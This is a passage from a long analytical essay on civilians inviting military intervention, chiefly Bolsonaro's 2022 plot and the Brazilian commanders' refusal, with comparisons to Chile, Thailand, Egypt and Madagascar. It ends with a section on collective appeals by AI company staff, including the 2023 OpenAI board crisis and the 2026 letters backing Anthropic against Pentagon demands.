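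In a Baker Institute article, Ben Hammou treats the January 8 attack as a failed attempt by civilians to instigate a coup. Neither the attack nor Bolsonaro's earlier plan was a coup attempt in Powell and Thyne's sense. Bolsonaro was still president in December, so his plan would have been a self-coup, and it never became overt. The crowd that tried to bring down Lula's government on January 8 was acting from outside the state apparatus. Brazilian criminal law defines the offense differently, and the Supreme Court has convicted Bolsonaro and many others of attempting a coup.

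### The argument from Article 142

Many Brazilians saw the army as a referee before 1964, and some still did under the 1988 constitution. Its Article 142 puts the armed forces under the "supreme authority" of the president. Their purpose is to defend the country, guarantee the constitutional powers (the executive, Congress and the courts) and, at the request of any of these, guarantee law and order.

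Bolsonaro's supporters argued that the Supreme Court was infringing on the president's powers and that the armed forces had a duty to protect those powers. *Brazilian military cannot intervene in government disputes, Supreme Court rules* (Mendoza, 2024) reports that Bolsonaro had made a version of this argument to his ministers in 2020. Brasil de Fato traces the arguments his allies used in 2022 to an opinion by the jurist Ives Gandra Martins.

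In a 2021 book, the lawyer Amauri Feres Saad accepted that the constitution didn't provide for a "moderating power", but thought the armed forces could still act to guarantee the constitutional powers. *Poder Moderador e Forças Armadas* (Continentino and Figueiredo, 2026) identifies him as one of the main drafters of the decree that Bolsonaro later discussed with the commanders.

On April 8, 2024, all 11 Supreme Court justices rejected the argument. The lead opinion, by Justice Luiz Fux (2024), makes several points:

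- The president's "supreme authority" places him at the top of the military hierarchy, but still under the constitution.
- Guaranteeing the constitutional powers means protecting all three from outside threats, such as an armed uprising. It doesn't mean helping one against another.
- The Supreme Court has the final say on what the constitution means, and officers who enforced their own reading would be taking over its job.
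- The president commands the armed forces, so they can't be a neutral referee between him and the other branches.

The last point is especially hard to answer because if the army could overrule the courts, the president could use it to escape any ruling he disliked. Fux notes that even Benjamin Constant, the French writer who developed the theory of a moderating power, wanted that power kept separate from the others.

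The history of the text is less clear. Fux quotes Ricardo Fiuza, who wrote the 1987 report on this part of the constitution, as denying that it placed the armed forces above the other powers. But Continentino and Figueiredo point out that Fiuza admitted writing his report with three army colonels, and that the military celebrated the final text for preserving its historical role. Officers and civilians may well have accepted the same words but understood them differently.

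The officers of 2022 also had good reason to know the court's view, since Justice Luís Roberto Barroso had rejected the moderating-power theory in June 2020. But his rejection was unlikely to persuade people who thought the court itself was the problem. Article 142, like Article 7 in Thailand, let them describe an illegal act as a constitutional duty.

### The camps and the draft decree

On November 11, 2022, while the camps were growing, the three commanders published a joint note to the country's institutions and people. They defended peaceful protest, criticized excesses by demonstrators and restrictions on rights by officials, and called the armed forces a moderating presence in Brazil's history. People in the camps could easily have taken the note as encouragement.

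The defense ministry sent another mixed message. Military experts who inspected the vote had found no fraud, but the minister, General Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, said their work could neither confirm nor deny that the election was sound, according to Jornal do Tocantins' *Ex-comandantes reforçam suspeitas e implicam Bolsonaro em investigação de trama golpista*.

Courthouse News reports that investigators say Bolsonaro revised a draft decree that would have imposed emergency rule and forced a new election. The main witness is Mauro Cid, his former aide, who made a plea deal and so had a reason to give prosecutors what they wanted. Cid told the Supreme Court in June 2025 that Bolsonaro had read the draft and asked for changes, according to Correio Braziliense (2025). The draft opened with about ten pages on alleged interference by the Supreme Court and other bodies. Cid said Bolsonaro removed the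 planned arrests of several officials but kept the arrest of Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice who also headed the electoral court at the time.

Evidence besides Cid's account supports the case. The army chief also said that Bolsonaro had shown the commanders a draft, and after the January attack the authorities found a version at the home of Anderson Torres, Bolsonaro's justice minister. That version would have declared a "state of defense", an emergency measure in the constitution, supposedly to protect the integrity of the election.

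The army chief told police that Torres attended one or two of the meetings at most, to explain the legal points. Torres disputed this. A court document published by Congresso em Foco (2026) sets out their conflicting statements for a session where the two men were to settle them. They also disagreed about how closely the draft shown on December 7 matched the one in Torres's house.

### What the three commanders are said to have answered

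Former army commander General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes told police in March 2024 that he had made it clear to Bolsonaro and Nogueira that the army "would not accept any act of institutional rupture", according to Brasil de Fato's *Ex-comandantes de Exército e FAB confirmam golpismo de Bolsonaro, mas divergem sobre ameaça de prisão* (2024). He confirmed his refusal before the Supreme Court in May 2025.

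Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior of the air force told police that he had also refused, and that he had told Bolsonaro there was no way to stay in power after his term ended. He added that Freire Gomes had discouraged Bolsonaro from using strained legal theories to justify emergency powers, Preto no Branco reports.

Both men said the navy's Admiral Almir Garnier gave a different answer. Freire Gomes recalled him putting himself "at the disposal" of the president. Baptista Júnior said Garnier had offered troops while they were discussing how to stop Lula from taking office, which Garnier denied. An admiral might use the phrase Freire Gomes recalled out of deference to his commander in chief, but an offer of troops in that discussion would be hard to explain as deference.

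The best-known part of the story, that Freire Gomes warned Bolsonaro he might have to arrest him, is also the least certain. Baptista Júnior said the warning was given, but Freire Gomes denied in court that he had threatened arrest. Correio Braziliense's *General confirma recusa ao golpe* (2025) reports that Freire Gomes had told police otherwise, but a year earlier Brasil de Fato reported that the two chiefs' police statements disagreed on this point. The two chiefs' accounts of the refusal itself agree.

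Unlike most plotters, Bolsonaro could summon the commanders and ask them, because he was their legal superior. This may have made the coordination problem easier to solve, but it also meant that a refusal from the army chief could end the plan. Garnier would have known he could not count on the army.

### The attack of January 8

Bolsonaro was in Florida when his supporters attacked. A majority of the Supreme Court later found that a group of the rioters had wanted to overthrow the elected government by calling for military intervention. The justices treated the attack as a collective crime, in which every participant contributed to the result. Itabira Online reports sentences of between three years and sixteen and a half years for one group of eight defendants, based partly on videos and messages the defendants had made.

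Article 142 would have allowed Lula to ask the army to restore order, but he put Brasília's police under federal control instead. The crowd's timing also made military help less likely. An officer who joined Bolsonaro in December could at least have claimed to be following the president, but by January 8 Lula was president and the officer would have had to turn against him.

### The trials and the defendants' account

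On September 11, 2025, a panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro and seven allies. It sentenced him to 27 years and three months for attempting a coup, attempting to abolish the democratic rule of law by violence, belonging to an armed criminal organization, and two offenses over the damage done on January 8. Garnier and Torres each received 24 years, Correio Braziliense (2025) reported. According to *Condenação de Bolsonaro é marco da história republicana* (Azedo, 2025), no Brazilian court had previously convicted a former president or officers of the highest rank of attempting a coup. The panel convicted four such officers, three generals and an admiral.

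Other trials followed. Brasil de Fato's *Coup plot* (2025) reports that the panel convicted five more people and acquitted one in December 2025. Those convicted included a retired general and the former head of the Federal Highway Police. Prosecutors accused another group, made up mainly of military officers, of planning to assassinate Lula, his running mate Geraldo Alckmin and Moraes.

Bolsonaro says he is the victim of political persecution. He told the court that he had discussed only constitutional options with the commanders and then dropped the matter. Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo and one of Bolsonaro's former ministers, testified that Bolsonaro never mentioned a coup plan and was "resigned" to the result, according to Correio Braziliense's *Em 10 minutos, Tarcísio faz a defesa de Bolsonaro* (2025). His testimony is weak evidence, because Bolsonaro could have kept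 such a plan from a political ally who had no troops to offer.

The defense had a stronger argument that Bolsonaro's acts didn't amount to an attempt, since he never signed the decree and no unit moved. Fux, who had written the opinion rejecting the Article 142 argument, was the only judge on the panel to vote to acquit Bolsonaro. He thought the panel lacked jurisdiction and that the evidence didn't show Bolsonaro had gone beyond preparation. Many people also objected to Moraes overseeing the case because he was an alleged target of the plot. These objections bear on whether the trial was fair and whether the acts were criminal, but they give little reason to doubt that the meetings took place, since Bolsonaro admitted discussing options with the commanders.

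Bolsonaro's lawyers appealed in October 2025, arguing that the judgment contained contradictions and omissions. Moraes (2025) ruled out a further kind of appeal because only one judge had voted to acquit, and he declared the convictions final on November 25.

### After the 2026 election

Lula beat Bolsonaro's son Flávio in a runoff in October 2026. Borges's *Vitória de Lula enterra planos de indulto para Bolsonaro* (2026) reports that the result ended plans for a presidential pardon for Bolsonaro and an amnesty for the January 8 convicts. In November, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Prosecutor Opposes Bolsonaro Review* (2026), the prosecutor-general asked the Supreme Court not to hear Bolsonaro's second attempt to undo his sentence.

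Bolsonaro may still get a shorter sentence. Earlier in 2026 Congress enacted a law that stops judges from adding the penalties for attempting a coup and for violently abolishing the democratic rule of law when someone commits both in the same context. The Supreme Court suspended the law while it considered challenges, but six of its ten members, including Moraes, had voted to uphold it by December 6. O Dia's *STF forma maioria para validar Dosimetria, que beneficia Bolsonaro* (2026) reports that the law could cut Bolsonaro's term to about 20 years. Moraes wants to recalculate sentences case by case, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

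The law could also help more than 450 people jailed over January 8. Voting is due to stay open until December 15, and a justice who asks for more time could delay the decision until March, according to Newsday's *Brazil's Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's 27-year sentence* (2026).

Bolsonaro, who is 71, is serving his sentence at home because of poor health. A separate ruling had already barred him from running for office until 2030. The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law that could reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's prison term* (2026) describes him as a potential candidate that year if he is allowed to run.

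### Why the commanders refused

Freire Gomes and Baptista Júnior attribute their refusal to professional norms. Their account carries weight because they gave evidence against a man they had served and against fellow officers. But by 2024, when they spoke to police, Lula was president and investigators were looking into the plot, so both men had good reason to present themselves as principled. They also seem to have had a fairly narrow idea of their duty. They refused to take part, but they didn't publicly expose the plan at the time, and both had signed the November note.

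Long service can't be the whole explanation either. The most experienced officers in the American survey described earlier were the most opposed to domestic deployments, but some of Brazil's most senior officers were among those convicted.

The evidence that the commanders were divided is also testimony, mainly from the two who refused, although the court believed them. The claim that this division prevented a coup is an inference, but a reasonable one, since the navy could hardly have controlled Brasília and the other big cities while the army and air force opposed it. The division helps explain why Garnier didn't act alone, but not why the other two commanders refused.

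Foreign pressure probably helped, but the evidence is circumstantial. American officials had urged Brazil to respect the election result, and President Joe Biden congratulated Lula on election night. In 1964 the United States had favored the conspirators and quickly welcomed the new government, but a commander who backed a coup in 2022 could expect isolation. Commanders might not expect the same in another crisis, since the American government later objected to Bolsonaro's trial.

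Recognition by Brazil's own institutions may have mattered more, though this too is an inference. The electoral court announced Lula's victory that night, and the speaker of the lower house, a Bolsonaro ally, accepted it. Much of the political class was visibly preparing for a new government. In 1964 the plotters had powerful governors behind them and a Congress willing to declare the presidency vacant. Bolsonaro had crowds outside the barracks, but neither Congress nor the courts seemed likely to legitimize his decree.

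The commanders may simply have thought the plan would fail. Baptista Júnior's remark that Bolsonaro could not stay in power after his term might have been a statement of principle, a prediction, or both. An officer who thought a coup was wrong would have given the same answer as one who thought it was hopeless. Freire Gomes's refusal probably mattered most, because any coup needed the army and the other officers knew it. It is much harder to know what he would have said if Congress had backed Bolsonaro.

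## What the cases share and where they differ

In Chile, Thailand and Egypt, soldiers overthrew elected governments that large numbers of civilians had turned against. Brazilian civilians asked the military to do the same, but the heads of the army and air force refused. The table compares the episodes, counting Thailand's two coups separately.

| | Chile, 1973 | Thailand, 2006 | Thailand, 2014 | Egypt, 2013 | Brazil, 2022–23 |
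|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who asked** | Opposition deputies, officers' wives and, by an admiral's account, a senator | People's Alliance for Democracy (PAD) | People's Democratic Reform Committee (PDRC), which usually said it opposed a coup | Protesters and uniformed police | Bolsonaro and his supporters |
| **How** | Resolution, demonstrations, private talks | Rallies, petition to the king | Blockades that stopped an election | Petition, mass marches | Camps outside barracks, draft decree, meetings with commanders |
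| **What officers had already planned** | Detailed plans in several regions | Little known, though transfers in July had weakened Thaksin's supporters | Disputed, though the army had been placing bunkers around Bangkok since March | Unclear, though generals expected the protests | Some officers joined the plot |
| **Who paid** | The CIA funded parties and press; most of the strikers' funding is unexplained | Unclear; Sondhi's own media promoted the rallies | Leaders, allies and donors, by Suthep's account | Sawiris; Emirati money is plausible but unproven | Unclear |
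| **Who endorsed the result** | Christian Democratic officials | The king received the plotters; PAD members joined their legislature | The king | ElBaradei, Tamarod, religious leaders, the Nour Party | No coup to endorse; the speaker of the lower house accepted Lula's victory |
| **What happened to those who asked** | The junta closed Congress and suspended their parties | Thaksin's allies won the next election | Some became ministers; courts later convicted the leaders | ElBaradei resigned and left; Badr entered parliament | Bolsonaro got 27 years; hundreds of supporters went to jail |

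The entries on officers' plans and on money are the least certain, because most of the evidence comes from people with a reason to hide or exaggerate what they did.

### Cause or cover

Officers in all four coups seem to have had motives of their own. Civilians mostly affected when they acted and how safe it looked.

Protesters probably contributed most to the 2014 coup in Thailand, where they stopped an election that could have ended the crisis. Protest contributed least to the Thai coup of 2006, when the generals were defending their control of promotions. Chilean officers were planning a coup long before the deputies voted, although the strikes gave them cover and the officers' wives helped bring down the general who stood in the way. In Egypt, a coup on July 3 is hard to imagine without the marches of June 30, but the security services had helped the marchers.

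Civilians who give officers cover can still cause a coup. In the earlier worked example, an officer who already wants the president gone stays out until a crowd makes failure less dangerous for him and success more likely. If a general will act only when he has something to show the public, his coup depends on the civilian who provides it.

Officers know how useful crowds can be, and some have called for demonstrations themselves. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch, 2023) describes how Zimbabwe's army at first failed to make Robert Mugabe resign in 2017, then encouraged people to demonstrate against him. Sisi also called for rallies, three weeks after his coup.

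### Which invitations worked

Crowds gathered in all five episodes, including the one in which the army refused to intervene. Crowd size doesn't seem to determine whether officers intervene. Sondhi's rally in Thailand in December 2005 drew about 80,000 people and Egypt's protests drew over a million, and both countries had a coup.

The size of a protest may matter more once officers attempt a coup. Koehler and Albrecht found that all 22 coups in their list of mass uprisings succeeded, whereas Gerling found that protests in Africa mainly raised the number of failed attempts. Koehler and Albrecht count only uprisings with more than 50,000 people or 3 percent of the population, while Gerling also counts ordinary strikes and riots.

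Civilians in Chile, Thailand and Brazil also made legal arguments for intervention, but the cases differed in whether a respected institution took their side. Chile's Chamber of Deputies did, and its Supreme Court had already warned of a breakdown of legality. Thailand's king rejected the PAD's reading of Article 7, but judges annulled an election in each crisis. Bolsonaro got no such help from Congress or the courts. An institution's backing may therefore matter more than a crowd's, but the evidence for this is a single refusal, by Brazil's commanders, who also faced less international tolerance for a coup than Chile's had.

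Private contact is the hardest form of invitation to judge, since both sides usually want to keep it secret. Officers can learn from it that civilians will help them govern. It can also end a plot quickly, as when Bolsonaro approached the people whose support he needed and the army chief refused.

In Chile, the best-documented case, the CIA's money went mainly to parties and newspapers rather than to coup plotters. The largest sums came after the coup in Egypt, when Gulf states immediately offered the new rulers a package worth $12 billion (Oxford University Press, 2016). That is more than 400,000 times the amount discussed in the disputed call about Tamarod's account. Aid on that scale makes it easier for new rulers to ignore foreign demands for democracy.

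### Madagascar, October 2025

Protesters in Madagascar put their position in writing three days before the army took power. Young people had been protesting since September 25, at first over water and power cuts. The United Nations said at least 22 people died in the first days. On October 11 an army unit called CAPSAT drove into the capital to join the protesters, and its commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, urged other forces to refuse orders to shoot. The same unit had helped President Andry Rajoelina take power in 2009.

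That night the movement, which called itself Gen Z, demanded Rajoelina's resignation and a national dialogue. It thanked CAPSAT but said "we do not seek a coup d'État", according to AFP's *Madagascar soldiers join protesters as thousands gather in Antananarivo* (2025). Randrianirina denied staging a coup, saying "We answered the people's calls", according to SBS's *Madagascar president says coup attempt 'underway' as protesters install new army chief*.

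In Madagascar, the formal invitation came from judges after soldiers had taken over. President Rajoelina fled. Michigan Public's *Military seizes power in Madagascar following anti-government protests* (2025) reports that parliament voted to remove him on October 14 and that Colonel Randrianirina announced minutes later that the army was in control. The constitutional court then endorsed a military-led transition, in effect "inviting" the colonel to power, as BTI Blog's *Madagascar's Unfinished Revolution* (2025) puts it.

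Amnesty International's *From Gen Z revolt to junta control* (2026) argues that the protesters created the conditions for the takeover by refusing to accept anything short of resignation. Their refusal did help leave the presidency empty, but they could demand that the president resign without wanting a colonel to replace him. Georgetown Security Studies Review puts more weight on the officers, arguing that they used the protests to manufacture legitimacy. Good Authority's *Madagascar zipped from mass protests to a military coup* (2025) says that Randrianirina had reportedly taken part in a mutiny plot in 2023. CAPSAT may well have decided to protect the crowd in response to the killings, but the decision to govern appears to have been the officers' own.

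Many protesters still welcomed the coup. One told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that it was "a popular revolution supported by a military unit". Others were uneasy within days. Olivia Rafetison, who led a coalition of protest groups, said in Reuters' *After army coup, Madagascar's Gen Z demand a voice* (2025) that "it went from 'protecting the people' to taking power". She said she wasn't against it but felt conflicted. On the night of the coup, Randrianirina had told her and other activists that he was listening, then cut the conversation short because the soldiers were tired.

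In Madagascar, the colonel who led the coup chose a prime minister without consulting the protest movement. Its leaders objected that the man had ties to the old government and warned that "our revolution will not be hijacked", according to the BBC's *Madagascar's Gen Z protesters angry at coup leader's choice of PM*. The colonel's choice is in some tension with work by Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, who describe coups by lower- and middle-ranking officers as challenges to the regime itself.

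A year later, in allAfrica's *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests and Rajoelina's Ouster* (2026), the activist Mihary Rakotondravelo said the protesters' basic demands were still unmet. Rakotondravelo's group sits on committees consulting on a new constitution, but that process has stalled. The presidential election is due in late 2027. In allAfrica's *Un an après, le basculement du 11 octobre 2025 divise encore* (2026), another early protester, Rocks, says the movement split the day CAPSAT joined it, and now regrets not seeking a post in the new institutions. In *Un an après le coup d'État militaire*, wa Nciko accuses the government of arbitrarily detaining opponents under the guise of fighting corruption.

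### How much influence civilians kept

After the four coups in the table, only the PDRC's leaders kept much influence for more than a couple of years. Some were still ministers when a court sentenced them in 2021. The PAD's members got seats in an appointed legislature, but Thaksin's allies won the next election. Chile's opposition parties gained no influence, and ElBaradei kept his for about six weeks.

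Four coups are too few to give a reliable rate, but there is good reason to expect this pattern. Officers need civilians to make a coup look justified, but they need them less once it is over, and by then the civilians have often sent their crowds home. Even a sincere promise may lapse, because, as Dahl and Gleditsch note, fewer than half of coup leaders are still in power two years later.

### Can popular support make a coup democratic?

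In *The Democratic Coup d'Etat*, the law professor Ozan Varol (2012) argues that some coups deserve to be called democratic, though every coup has undemocratic features. In these coups, the military responds to popular opposition to an authoritarian regime, overthrows it and governs only until free and fair elections. His examples are Turkey in 1960, Portugal in 1974 and Egypt in 2011. He doesn't think the officers are selfless, and expects them to write their own preferences into the new constitution. Roth (2012), in *A Commentary on Ozan Varol's "The Democratic Coup d'Etat"*, supports Varol on the grounds that a change of government should be judged by its substance instead of its form.

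Varol's category is narrower than the phrase "democratic coup" suggests. It excludes coups against elected democratic governments, however large the protests. It also requires elections after the coup, so nobody can tell on the day whether a coup qualifies. Almost every coup leader promises elections. Egypt's army allowed them after the 2011 coup, then overthrew the winner.

Some statistical evidence supports optimism. Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found that most coups since 1991 have led to competitive elections within five years, according to Pacific Standard's *The Success of the Military Coup*. Before then, most successful coups installed durable rulers. But an election can follow a coup without making the country democratic, as Sisi's victory in 2014 showed.

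Dahl and Gleditsch tested whether protest changes what a coup leads to. They used data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2019 and the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). They counted nonviolent campaigns of more than 1,000 people demanding a change of regime, and assumed that the effects of coups and campaigns halve every two years. Adding up their estimates gives these predicted changes in a country's score in the first year:

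| | Non-democracies only | All countries |
|---|---|---|
| Protest campaign, no coup | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Successful coup, no campaign | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Successful coup and campaign | +1.7 | +0.1 |

A successful coup is much less harmful to democracy when there is also a protest campaign. Dahl and Gleditsch argue that this is because a new ruler who faces both a divided elite and a mobilized public has more reason to offer reforms. In Portugal the officers hadn't set out to create a democracy, but mass demonstrations after the coup helped secure one.

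For a protester deciding whether to welcome soldiers, the useful comparison is between the first and third rows. A coup adds somewhat to what protest achieves alone in non-democracies, but cancels nearly all of the gain from protest across all countries. The combined estimates are imprecise. The second column is more relevant here because all four coups in the earlier table removed governments that had won elections.

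Dahl and Gleditsch also don't distinguish campaigns for military rule from campaigns against it. Ben Hammou's comparison of Sudan's 2019 protests for civilian rule with its 2021 protests for a coup suggests that this distinction matters a great deal.

Critics of the "democratic coup" also look at officers' motives. Koehler and Albrecht find that coups during mass uprisings usually lead to continued instability and illiberal politics, because commanders remove the ruler to preserve the regime. ADF Magazine's *Madagascar Faces Uncertain Future Under Military Rule* (2026) quotes Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell, who likewise say that many coups are meant to contain revolutionary demands.

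The most useful comparison may be with armies that abandon a ruler without taking power themselves. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer 2018) covers 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful crowds demanded that an autocrat go and the army had to choose a side. In 15 of them, the army refused to repress the protesters but didn't seize power, and 12 of those countries were democracies five years later. In six others, the army staged a coup. Five-year results are available for five of those six, and only Pakistan after 1969 was a democracy at that point.

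These counts depend on debatable labels. Koehler and Albrecht treat Mali in 1991 and Romania in 1989 as coups, but Croissant and colleagues don't. Reclassifying both would give 3 democracies after 7 coups and 11 after 14 refusals, which is still a large gap. Countries whose armies decline power may also have had better prospects to begin with.

Neu (2021) advises activists to encourage soldiers to defect while discouraging them from taking over. Benin's protesters managed this in 1990. They let the army take part in a national conference on the transition, where it won some favorable resolutions but didn't get to rule. In Madagascar, soldiers defected on October 11, and a coup followed on October 14.

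Researchers still disagree about the average effect of coups on democracy. *Are coups good for democracy?*, by Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues, explains that the dispute is partly over whether to compare each dictatorship or each country with itself over time. The Monkey Cage's *It's been one year since Zimbabwe toppled Mugabe* (2018) argues that democracy follows coups more often than most people realize, but that encouraging coups to promote democracy can be disastrous. That warning seems right, especially where voters chose the government.

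### The coups that didn't happen

Chile, Thailand and Egypt are famous examples because coups happened there. Nearly all such cases involve mass protest and polarization, so anyone who studies only them may conclude that these conditions usually lead to a coup. Correcting this selection bias requires counting the countries that had mass protests but no coup.

Many mass uprisings do not lead to a coup. Koehler and Albrecht's list includes 55 without a coup and 22 with one. Among Croissant and colleagues' 40 crises, 34 had no coup, and the army most often responded by attacking the protesters. Madagascar's protests were part of a wave that also reached Kenya, Nepal, Morocco, Peru and Indonesia. When Good Authority surveyed that wave in October 2025, Nepal's prime minister had resigned and Kenya's protesters had limited new taxes, but only Madagascar's protests had ended in a military takeover.

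Invitations are harder to count than protests. A general who privately turns down a politician has little reason to tell anyone, and the politician has even less. Brazil's commanders gave their accounts of what they told Bolsonaro because police and judges questioned them, which is how the public knows about them.

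## When AI company staff and outsiders have acted together, 2023 to 2026

Staff at AI companies have made several collective appeals since 2023, mostly through open letters. Outsiders organized one of the letters, and an outside company's offer of jobs made another much safer to sign. If an outsider has privately asked AI staff to break the rules, we probably wouldn't know, for the same reason that we rarely hear about a general who turns down a politician's invitation to intervene.

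In these episodes, staff threatened to resign, signed letters and filed a court brief, all of which are legal. None of the episodes was a coup, because AI companies aren't part of the state and nobody was trying to seize a government.

Most of the people who signed were also not AI insiders, here meaning people whose position in an AI company gives them access to its most capable models, their training or their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Staff without this access, such as lawyers and salespeople, can also sign a letter.

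### OpenAI, November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Much of what we know about how the board used that power comes from testimony in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had put in $13 billion and held a license to use and sell its technology (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Piedmont Exedra also reports that Natasha McCauley, then a director, testified in a deposition that the nonprofit had been "structured to resist pressure from investors".

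On November 17, four directors, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, voted unanimously to fire Altman. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, RTÉ reports. In his report, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that was bad for developing safe artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across the board).

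Another of the four, Helen Toner, explained her reasons in a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) covered. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She also said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

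The law firm WilmerHale later investigated the firing for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, has said the review found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development were not the basis for the decision. This is compatible with Toner's account, since directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them about safety have a problem even if no particular product worries them. But the review was for a board that had already decided to work with Altman, so it isn't entirely independent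 evidence that he should have stayed.

Toner said the directors expected Altman to fight back if he got any hint of the plan, so they consulted almost nobody in advance except their lawyers. Secrecy let them act, but it left them with no allies among the staff or investors when the news came out. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he hadn't known about the firing beforehand and couldn't get clear answers about the reasons. He called it "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Gerut's (2024) *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* reports that WilmerHale found the board hadn't realized the firing would destabilize the company.

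### The staff letter and Microsoft's offer

Over the weekend, staff and investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. On Monday, employees published a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him. Early reports counted nearly 500 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 staff had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

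The employees wrote that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and lacked competence, judgment and care for its mission and staff. They also complained that the board had replaced the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, within two days of its first decision. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes their closing threat that they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary run by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had quit in protest.

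The employees who signed probably had other reasons too. Toner said employees heard that either Altman would return or OpenAI would be destroyed, and that many people were afraid to oppose him because he had a history of retaliating. Employees also had money at stake, because they expected a chance to sell some of their shares. So the 97 percent who signed were surely not all convinced that Altman had been honest with the board. Once most of the company had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out and had to work for Altman if he won.

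The letter was a public signal, like a huge demonstration, because it showed everyone at OpenAI that hundreds of colleagues were prepared to leave. But it was much easier to organize than a coup, because employees can safely ask each other whether they plan to sign.

Microsoft made signing even safer by offering a job to every OpenAI employee. In the earlier example, where an employee gains 10 from success and loses 30 from failure, he should sign only if he thinks the chance of success is above 75 percent. If a guaranteed job cuts his loss to 5, the threshold falls to 5/15, or about 33 percent. These numbers are invented, but any cut in the loss lowers the threshold. Each employee also knew that the offer had made his colleagues bolder.

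The offer was believable because Microsoft had its own reasons for making it. Nadella testified that he worried about employees leaving in large numbers and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work at Microsoft.

There's no good evidence that Microsoft instigated the revolt. Nadella says the firing surprised him, and OpenAI's staff had their own grievances. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that Microsoft signaled it wouldn't oppose Altman's return to OpenAI, so it was not simply trying to take the company's employees. But its offer probably made the staff's threat to leave much more credible.

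Sutskever was the first director to change sides. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that by Monday he was saying he "deeply regrets" his part in the firing and was threatening to quit himself. The other three held out a little longer, but five days after the firing, the board voted to reinstate Altman. Sutskever testified in court that his reversal was "a Hail Mary" and that he had been concerned the instability would destroy OpenAI.

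The board had formal authority in this dispute and lost even though it kept its legal powers. It could still hire and fire a chief executive, but there would soon have been almost no company left to run. Three of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman left the board. The jury in Musk's lawsuit saw text messages in which Nadella and Altman discussed who the new directors should be. The governance structure was meant to resist investors, but the largest investor's chief executive was helping to choose the new directors.

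This result was remarkable, but the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had only 770 employees, the dispute was about one popular leader, and a wealthy company wanted to hire all the staff. They were also asking to restore the previous chief executive, so they didn't have to agree on anything new.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In early 2026, staff at rival companies took sides in a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The department wanted AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their systems in classified operations, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

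Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that defense officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to make its products available, or to designate it a "supply-chain risk", which would cut off its sales to the Pentagon's suppliers. On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not comply. He called the threats "inherently contradictory", since the risk designation treated Claude as a danger to national security and use of the Act treated it as essential.

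By then an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" was circulating among staff at Google and OpenAI. The signers asked their own leaders to stand together and keep refusing the department's demands on domestic surveillance and weapons that kill without human oversight. They accused the department of "trying to divide each company with fear" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A company that would rather refuse may give in if it expects its competitors to, so it helped that the letter publicly showed people at the other companies felt the same way.

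The letter's organizers were outsiders who didn't work at Google or OpenAI and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They confirmed that each signer was a current employee but let people sign anonymously, and about half did. An employee could add to the count without his manager learning his name, and readers could still trust the count, which partly solved a problem that plotters also face.

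The letter began with about 225 signatures, according to The Decoder, and had more than 330 by February 27. The following Monday it had 691 from Google employees and 96 from OpenAI employees, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. It eventually drew nearly a thousand. That is a lot of people, but a far smaller share of these large companies' staff than the 97 percent of OpenAI's staff who signed the 2023 letter.

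More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Google's Gemini models. Activist groups of tech workers, including Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and No Tech for Apartheid, published their own open letter. According to HCAMag, the letters as a whole asked companies to limit or reject contracts that would enable mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. These appeals went to management, so they did not ask individual engineers to sabotage a system or leak its weights.

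The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk anyway, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, according to *Tech Workers Draw a Line* (2026). Altman then made a deal with the Pentagon.

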